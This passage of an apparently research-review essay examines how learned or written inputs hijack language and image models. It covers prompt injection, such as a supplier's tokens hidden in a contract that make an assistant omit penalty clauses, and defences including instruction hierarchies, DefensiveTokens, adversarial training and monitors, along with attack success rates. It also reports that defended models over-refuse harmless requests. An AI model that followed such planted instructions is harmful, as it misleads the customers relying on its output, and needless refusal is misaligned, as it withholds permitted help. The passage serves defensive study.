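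An attacker may not need optimisation. When Zou and colleagues' suffixes failed to make GPT-3.5 comply with some requests, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request by hand, and this was enough for nearly all of them, though the suffixes probably helped. In the Eiffel Tower test, the written instruction succeeded on 100% of the questions and the best image on 85%. Bailey and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers hijacked real applications with written text alone, typing it in or planting it in data the model would retrieve. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It requires no gradients, and the attacker doesn't have to know which model the application uses.

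Optimised programs are most useful to attackers who need something that written text can't provide, such as an exact output or an image that looks harmless to the user. Poor transfer between models doesn't protect the victims of backdoored prompts, because a shared prompt comes with the name of the model it was made for, and the user loads it on that model.

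## 2024–2026: Whether a provider can permit tuning and prevent hijacking

A provider may want to let developers tune prompts for its model while stopping strangers from hijacking it. The provider can't do this by inspecting prompts alone, because the same learned input can be an adaptation or a hijack depending on who supplies it.

### Four roles and one contract

Four parties can influence what a deployed model does. The model owner trains it and sets its terms of use. An application developer builds a product on the model, and a user works with that product. A third party writes a document or makes an image that the model processes during the user's task.

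Suppose a developer builds a document assistant for warehouse managers, who only want to know prices and delivery dates. The developer collects contracts and short summaries that leave out the penalty clauses, and learns a sequence of tokens that makes the model write such summaries. If the model owner's terms allow this, it is ordinary prompt tuning. Now suppose a supplier prints the same tokens in tiny type at the end of a contract. A customer gives this contract to another company's assistant, which is meant to produce complete summaries. The model leaves out the penalty clause, and the customer signs without knowing about it. The tokens have the same effect in both cases, but nobody entitled to direct the second assistant authorised them.

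If a model receives a contract x and tokens a as one unmarked text, the probability it assigns to a summary y, p(y | x, a), is the same whoever wrote a. Training cannot make the model treat identical inputs differently. The model would need a further input r that records where the tokens came from, so that it could compute p(y | x, a, r).

Whether someone is a user or a developer doesn't determine who is at fault, either. A user who types the tokens may just want a shorter summary, while a developer who sells captcha solving against the owner's terms is hijacking the model. Ye and colleagues note that if a user runs a prompt shared by an online community and the output harms somebody else, it's unclear whether the model's developer, the prompt's designer or the system's operator is legally liable.

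### Closing the embedding layer

A provider can accept text and images but refuse vectors. This keeps outsiders from using learned embeddings on a hosted model, but it also blocks legitimate soft prompts. Ye and colleagues point out that customers without access to gradients have to write prompts by hand or use less efficient search methods. A provider could avoid some of this loss by training soft prompts for its customers.

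Closing the embedding layer does not protect the customer from the supplier's contract, because the supplier never had access to that layer. The supplier's tokens reach the model as text, or as pixels if the contract is a scan.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, measured how much an attacker can do with text alone. They planted an instruction to print "Hacked" in the data given to four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no added defence. The best of three handwritten versions worked about 75% of the time on average. Adding tokens found with GCG, the gradient-based search, raised this to 95%, so hiding the gradients would have lowered this attacker's success rate by only about 20 points.

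None of these restrictions apply to open-weight models, which attackers can also use to prepare inputs for services that host the same model.

### Adversarial training

A provider could also make the model less sensitive to crafted inputs in general. In 2018, adversarial training did not stop a frame from making an image classifier classify digits. Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2025) provide much more detailed evidence in *Endowing Visual Reprogramming with Adversarial Robustness*, although they aimed to protect reprogrammed models, not to prevent reprogramming.

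Two versions of XCiT-S12, a transformer trained on ImageNet, were reprogrammed to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. The "padding" method places a small picture inside a learned border, while the "full image" method enlarges the picture and overlays a learned pattern on it.

| Input map | Output map | Accuracy, ordinary model (%) | Accuracy, adversarially trained model (%) |
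|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Random | 68.5 | 35.7 |
| Padding | Iterative | 73.0 | 40.9 |
| Padding | Learned layer | 80.7 | 67.7 |
| Full image | Random | 70.1 | 49.6 |
| Full image | Iterative | 88.0 | 71.7 |
| Full image | Learned layer | 93.8 | 92.0 |

Adversarial training can hinder reprogramming, and it almost halved accuracy when the hijacker used padding and random label mapping. With a full-image pattern and a learned output layer, the loss was less than two points, although on traffic signs accuracy with the same combination fell from 88.7% to 80.6%. A provider could rule out the learned layer by returning only the top label, but a hijacker could still reach 71.7% on CIFAR-10 with iterative label mapping.

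Adversarial training is more useful for protecting a developer's adapted model from third parties. Zhou and colleagues tested this with photographs altered to cause errors, changing each pixel by up to 1.6% of the brightness range. With the best maps, the reprogrammed ordinary model classified 12.1% of the altered photographs correctly. This rose to 38.5% when they started from the adversarially trained model, and to 57.1% when they also used altered photographs while learning the program. Accuracy on unaltered photographs was still 89.6%.

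This is a real improvement, but the model still got more than two-fifths of the altered photographs wrong. The test also covers only faint changes meant to cause errors, but a third party giving the model a new task may not need to keep the changes faint.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues had reported a much less encouraging result in 2024, in the same study that measured how visual prompts leak their training data. They found that training prompts on altered images made the prompts nearly useless. With ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 23.1% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and from 8.3% to 0.8% on altered ones. They suggest this may be because the frozen model was trained on a different dataset.

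That can't be the whole explanation, because Zhou and colleagues also used frozen ImageNet models. When they combined ordinary XCiT-S12 with adversarially trained patterns and a learned layer, accuracy on altered images rose from 12.1% to 44.4%, while accuracy on unaltered ones fell by 19 points. Their pixel changes were half as large, and their patterns covered the whole picture. With padding and random labels on CIFAR-100, however, their accuracy on unaltered images also collapsed, from 22.3% to 1.7%. The programs may have too few adjustable values for adversarial training, which Zhou and colleagues give as a possible reason for their own more limited gains.

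Chen, Zhang and colleagues had more success when they computed the altered images on a separate ResNet-18 instead of on the reprogrammed model. For ResNet-50, accuracy on altered images rose from 35.6% to 63.0%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 86.3% to 70.4%. The success rate of membership inference attacks also fell, from 68.9% to 55.3%, where guessing gives 50%. For ConvNeXt, it fell from 80.1% to 50.3% with almost no loss of accuracy. Chen, Zhang and colleagues think these attacks may have become less successful because the prompts were never trained on the original images.

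The privacy result is impressive because adversarial training usually makes such leaks worse. The robustness result is weaker evidence, since ResNet-18 produced the altered images for both training and testing. An attacker could use a different network or query the reprogrammed model directly.

### Marking who is speaking

Adversarial training gives the model no information about who wrote an input. Chat models can get this information from the special markers that applications put around messages from different sources. However, if a developer pastes a contract into the same message as an instruction such as "Summarize the following text", the markers don't separate the two.

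Eric Wallace, who had worked on universal triggers and AutoPrompt, later tried to make models use these markers. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares language models to a computer that runs every program with full privileges. It proposes ranking the application developer's system message first, the user's message second, and text from tools and web pages last.

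They didn't want a model that ignores everyone but the developer. If a developer sets up a bot to sell cars and a user asks it to speak Spanish, it should do so, because the request fits its task. If the user tells it to sell a car for $1, it should not comply. They therefore trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of examples:

- For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts in messages of different rank, and trained the model to satisfy them all.
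- For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if it couldn't otherwise proceed.

In the contract example, the model's input would be the contract with the supplier's tokens in it, but its target would be the summary of the contract with those tokens removed.

The training improved resistance to attacks by up to 63%, and by up to 34% for kinds of attack that Wallace and colleagues had left out of the training data. It worked much better than describing the ranking in the system message. But the model refused some harmless requests more often, mainly ones that resembled attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks would probably still succeed.

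They also trained the model never to follow instructions it finds while browsing or using tools. This rule suits contracts, but not a user who asks an assistant to follow the steps in a manual. They list a more flexible rule as future work.

### OpenAI's figures for 2026

OpenAI later separated its own messages from those of application developers, which gives the hierarchy one level for each of the four roles. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express it as a rule that narrows down the acceptable answers. Let Bᵢ₋₁ be the answers that remain after considering all the higher roles, and Cᵢ the answers that satisfy role i. Then

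Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if any answers remain

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

Suppose the developer asks for at most five bullet points, the user asks for a summary, and the contract contains an instruction to leave out the penalties. A five-point summary can omit the penalties and still satisfy the developer and the user, so under a literal reading of the rule, the model should follow the contract's instruction. If the user had asked for a list of all penalties, no answer could satisfy both that request and the instruction, and the model would ignore the instruction. The rule protects the customer only if somebody with more authority has asked for a complete summary or told the model to treat documents purely as data.

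Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on this hierarchy using simple tasks that a short program can grade, such as keeping a PIN secret. A second language model wrote the conflicting messages, tested them on GPT-5-Mini, and revised them based on which ones worked, so the attacks became harder to resist as GPT-5-Mini improved.

They then paid 127 people to attack the model and offered bounties for successful attacks. The attackers could revise their messages as often as they liked. In one version of the test, a second copy of the trained model also checked each answer for violations of the hierarchy.

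| Model | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Tasks with a successful attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 32.8 | 36.2 |
| After training | 265 | 52.4 | 11.7 |
| After training, with the checker | 268 | 43.1 | 7.1 |

Training clearly helped, since the attackers succeeded a third as often even though they tried harder. The checker's benefit is less certain, because a difference of 4.6 points is less than two standard errors with this many tasks. The tasks were also the same types as in training, so the model may be easier to attack on other types.

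For instructions hidden in data, the results depended heavily on the test. On OpenAI's internal collection of attacks, which includes attempts to make an assistant send malicious emails, the share the model resisted rose from 44% to 100%. On CyberSecEval 2, a public test, it rose only from 88% to 91%. Both use fixed attacks that don't adapt to the model, so the 100% doesn't mean the problem is solved.

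The training raised the share of correct responses from 84% to 95% when the user contradicted OpenAI's system message, but the share stayed at 86% when the developer contradicted it. The trained model was therefore no better at stopping developers from overriding the model owner, which is the relevant case for a provider worried about misuse by its own customers.

Training also made GPT-5-Mini somewhat less useful for ordinary questions. It gave users better answers than OpenAI's older model o1 71% of the time before training and 66% afterwards. When Guo and colleagues left out the examples that teach the model not to refuse harmless requests, average resistance to attacks rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the helpfulness score fell from 77.3% to 61.3%, so a provider that measured only attack success would have chosen the less helpful model.

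The markers must also be accurate. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that training a model to trust privileged text gives more influence to any text wrongly marked as privileged.

### A soft prompt that resists hijacking

Chen, Wang and colleagues used prompt tuning itself as the defence. Their method, DefensiveTokens, learns five vectors that a provider can release with its model and a developer can place before the input. For Llama 3.1 8B, these vectors are the same size as a five-vector prompt for T5-XXL.

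They began with 51,000 ordinary instructions and recorded the frozen model's answers. They then hid a conflicting instruction in the data of half the examples and trained the vectors to make the model reproduce its original answers. This is ordinary prompt tuning, except that the examples cover many tasks and the vectors have to preserve the model's behaviour on all of them. Training took an hour on four GPUs.

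The table shows how often the hidden instruction succeeded, averaged across the four open-weight models. In the "written reminder" column, the developer repeats the user's task after the data. In the last column, the researchers trained all the model's weights on the same kind of examples.

| Test | No defence (%) | Written reminder (%) | DefensiveTokens (%) | All weights trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
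| AlpacaFarm, handwritten attacks | 74.6 | 68.4 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| AlpacaFarm, GCG | 95.2 | 99.8 | 48.8 | 28.8 |
| SEP | 79.6 | 64.3 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| TaskTracker | 27.0 | 11.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| CyberSecEval 2 | 40.5 | 39.6 | 10.9 | 8.2 |
| InjecAgent (calling outside services) | 26.6 | 12.8 | 5.2 | 0.6 |

Five vectors protected nearly as well against handwritten attacks as retraining the whole model. A single vector was enough to reduce the attack success rate on AlpacaFarm to below 1% for the two Llama models. The quality of ordinary answers hardly changed on average. A developer who doesn't need the protection can leave the vectors out.

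The protection is much weaker against GCG, which still succeeded almost half the time. Chen, Wang and colleagues made this a demanding test by giving the attacker the model's weights and the defensive vectors. An outsider attacking a closed service would have neither, but a provider that publishes both gives attackers the same access.

The results also show that keeping the embedding layer closed lets the provider use a kind of input that third parties can't. The learned vectors are more than a hundred times as large as the embeddings of real tokens, measured by the sum of their absolute values, so a supplier couldn't write anything like them in a contract.

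DefensiveTokens is designed for cases where the user is honest and only the data is hostile. It isn't meant to stop users who try to get around a model's safety training or a developer's restrictions, and someone running an open-weight model can leave the vectors out.

*REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) uses model reprogramming to protect a developer whose downloaded model may contain a backdoor. Unlike some defences, it does not try to reconstruct the trigger first. Reprogramming works here because the developer controls both the model's inputs and how its outputs are read. An input map that changes every picture can also disrupt the trigger, and a new output map can break the link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen label. The backdoor stays in the model, so anyone who uses it without the two maps is still exposed. A ban on learned input maps would also rule out this defence.

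### Limiting what a model can learn to do

A model owner can also try to prevent unwanted adaptation during the original training. In non-transferable learning, the owner trains the model to do well on authorised data and badly on other data. A simple version minimises

loss on authorised data − λ · loss on unauthorised data

where λ sets how much the owner cares about the restriction. The second loss needs an upper limit, because otherwise the model could keep lowering the total just by getting worse on unauthorised data. A company might use this to sell a classifier that works on photographs of products but not on medical scans.

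A hijacker can get around this training with a learned program. The training makes the model fail on unaltered unauthorised images, but the program changes the images before the model receives them. Tests with weak programs could also mislead, as Zhou and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier seemed hard to adapt until they used better maps. An owner who wanted to rule out a use would have to test the strongest available maps and might still miss a better one.

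The method also requires the owner to know which data to exclude. That is reasonable for captchas, but it doesn't help with the contract, because the supplier and the honest developer both want the model to summarise contracts. Excluding whole kinds of data from a general-purpose model would also prevent many legitimate adaptations. Ye and colleagues describe the same conflict for safeguards in general, which can suppress useful adaptation if they are too strict and allow misuse if they are too lenient.

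### Watching for off-task use

A provider that can't prevent every hijack can still watch for signs of one. The 2018 counting frame would stand out in a service's records because every query had the same border and every answer was one of ten animals. Another sign is the same image sent dozens of times with slightly different borders, which happens when a hijacker learns a program through queries, as Tsai and colleagues did. But a hijacker could avoid these signs by hiding the program in ordinary photographs or by using YORO, which trains no pixels.

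For language models, the usual approach is to have another model check inputs or outputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues note that such detectors refuse to answer when they find an attack, so the customer would get no summary of a contract they still need to read. Guo and colleagues found that several additional safeguards, including their checker, became less worthwhile after they trained GPT-5-Mini on the hierarchy. Against fixed attacks, some safeguards slightly improved resistance but reduced capability by more, and others made both worse.

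The checker was more useful against an attacker that learns. Guo and colleagues trained a language model to attack the finished GPT-5-Mini, which they kept frozen. The attacker's success rate started low and rose throughout training, but it rose more slowly with the checker in place.

Wallace and colleagues also suggest asking users to approve certain actions. This would help if a hijacked assistant tried to email a contract to a stranger, since the user would see the address. It wouldn't help with the missing penalty clause, because the summary would still describe the right contract. To notice the omission, a checker would have to compare the summary with the whole document and know what the customer considers important.

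### Whether steering and hijacking can be separated

Ye and colleagues argue that adaptation and attack both depend on a network's sensitivity to its inputs. If so, making a model easier to steer also makes it easier to hijack. They call preventing harmful reprogramming an unsolved problem. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a similar diagnosis, that language models have no mechanism for telling instructions from data.

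A provider could make an image classifier harder to hijack mainly by making it harder for everyone to adapt. The classifier receives only pixels, with no record of who chose them, and the maps that worked best for ordinary reprogramming also worked best on the adversarially trained model.

Language models can do better when they are trained to take account of who is speaking. After Guo and colleagues trained a model this way, attackers succeeded on a third as many tasks, while the model's score on one test of harmless instructions fell only from 91% to 90%. This suggests that steerability and hijackability are not a single quantity, since one fell much more than the other. The model is still sensitive to its inputs, but its response now depends more on the role attached to them.

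However, this separation is incomplete. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites recent evaluations in which commercial models still gave users' requests too much weight relative to the system message. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that attackers who adapt to published defences can get past them.

Training on roles also can't make a document assistant ignore the contract it is summarizing, because the summary has to depend on what the contract says. The training can teach the model to disregard a command such as "leave out the penalties", but the supplier could instead bury a penalty in a long definition or describe it as a routine fee. The model might then leave the penalty out because it seems unimportant. The contract would contain no command to disregard, and marking it as untrusted wouldn't help the model identify which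 clauses matter.
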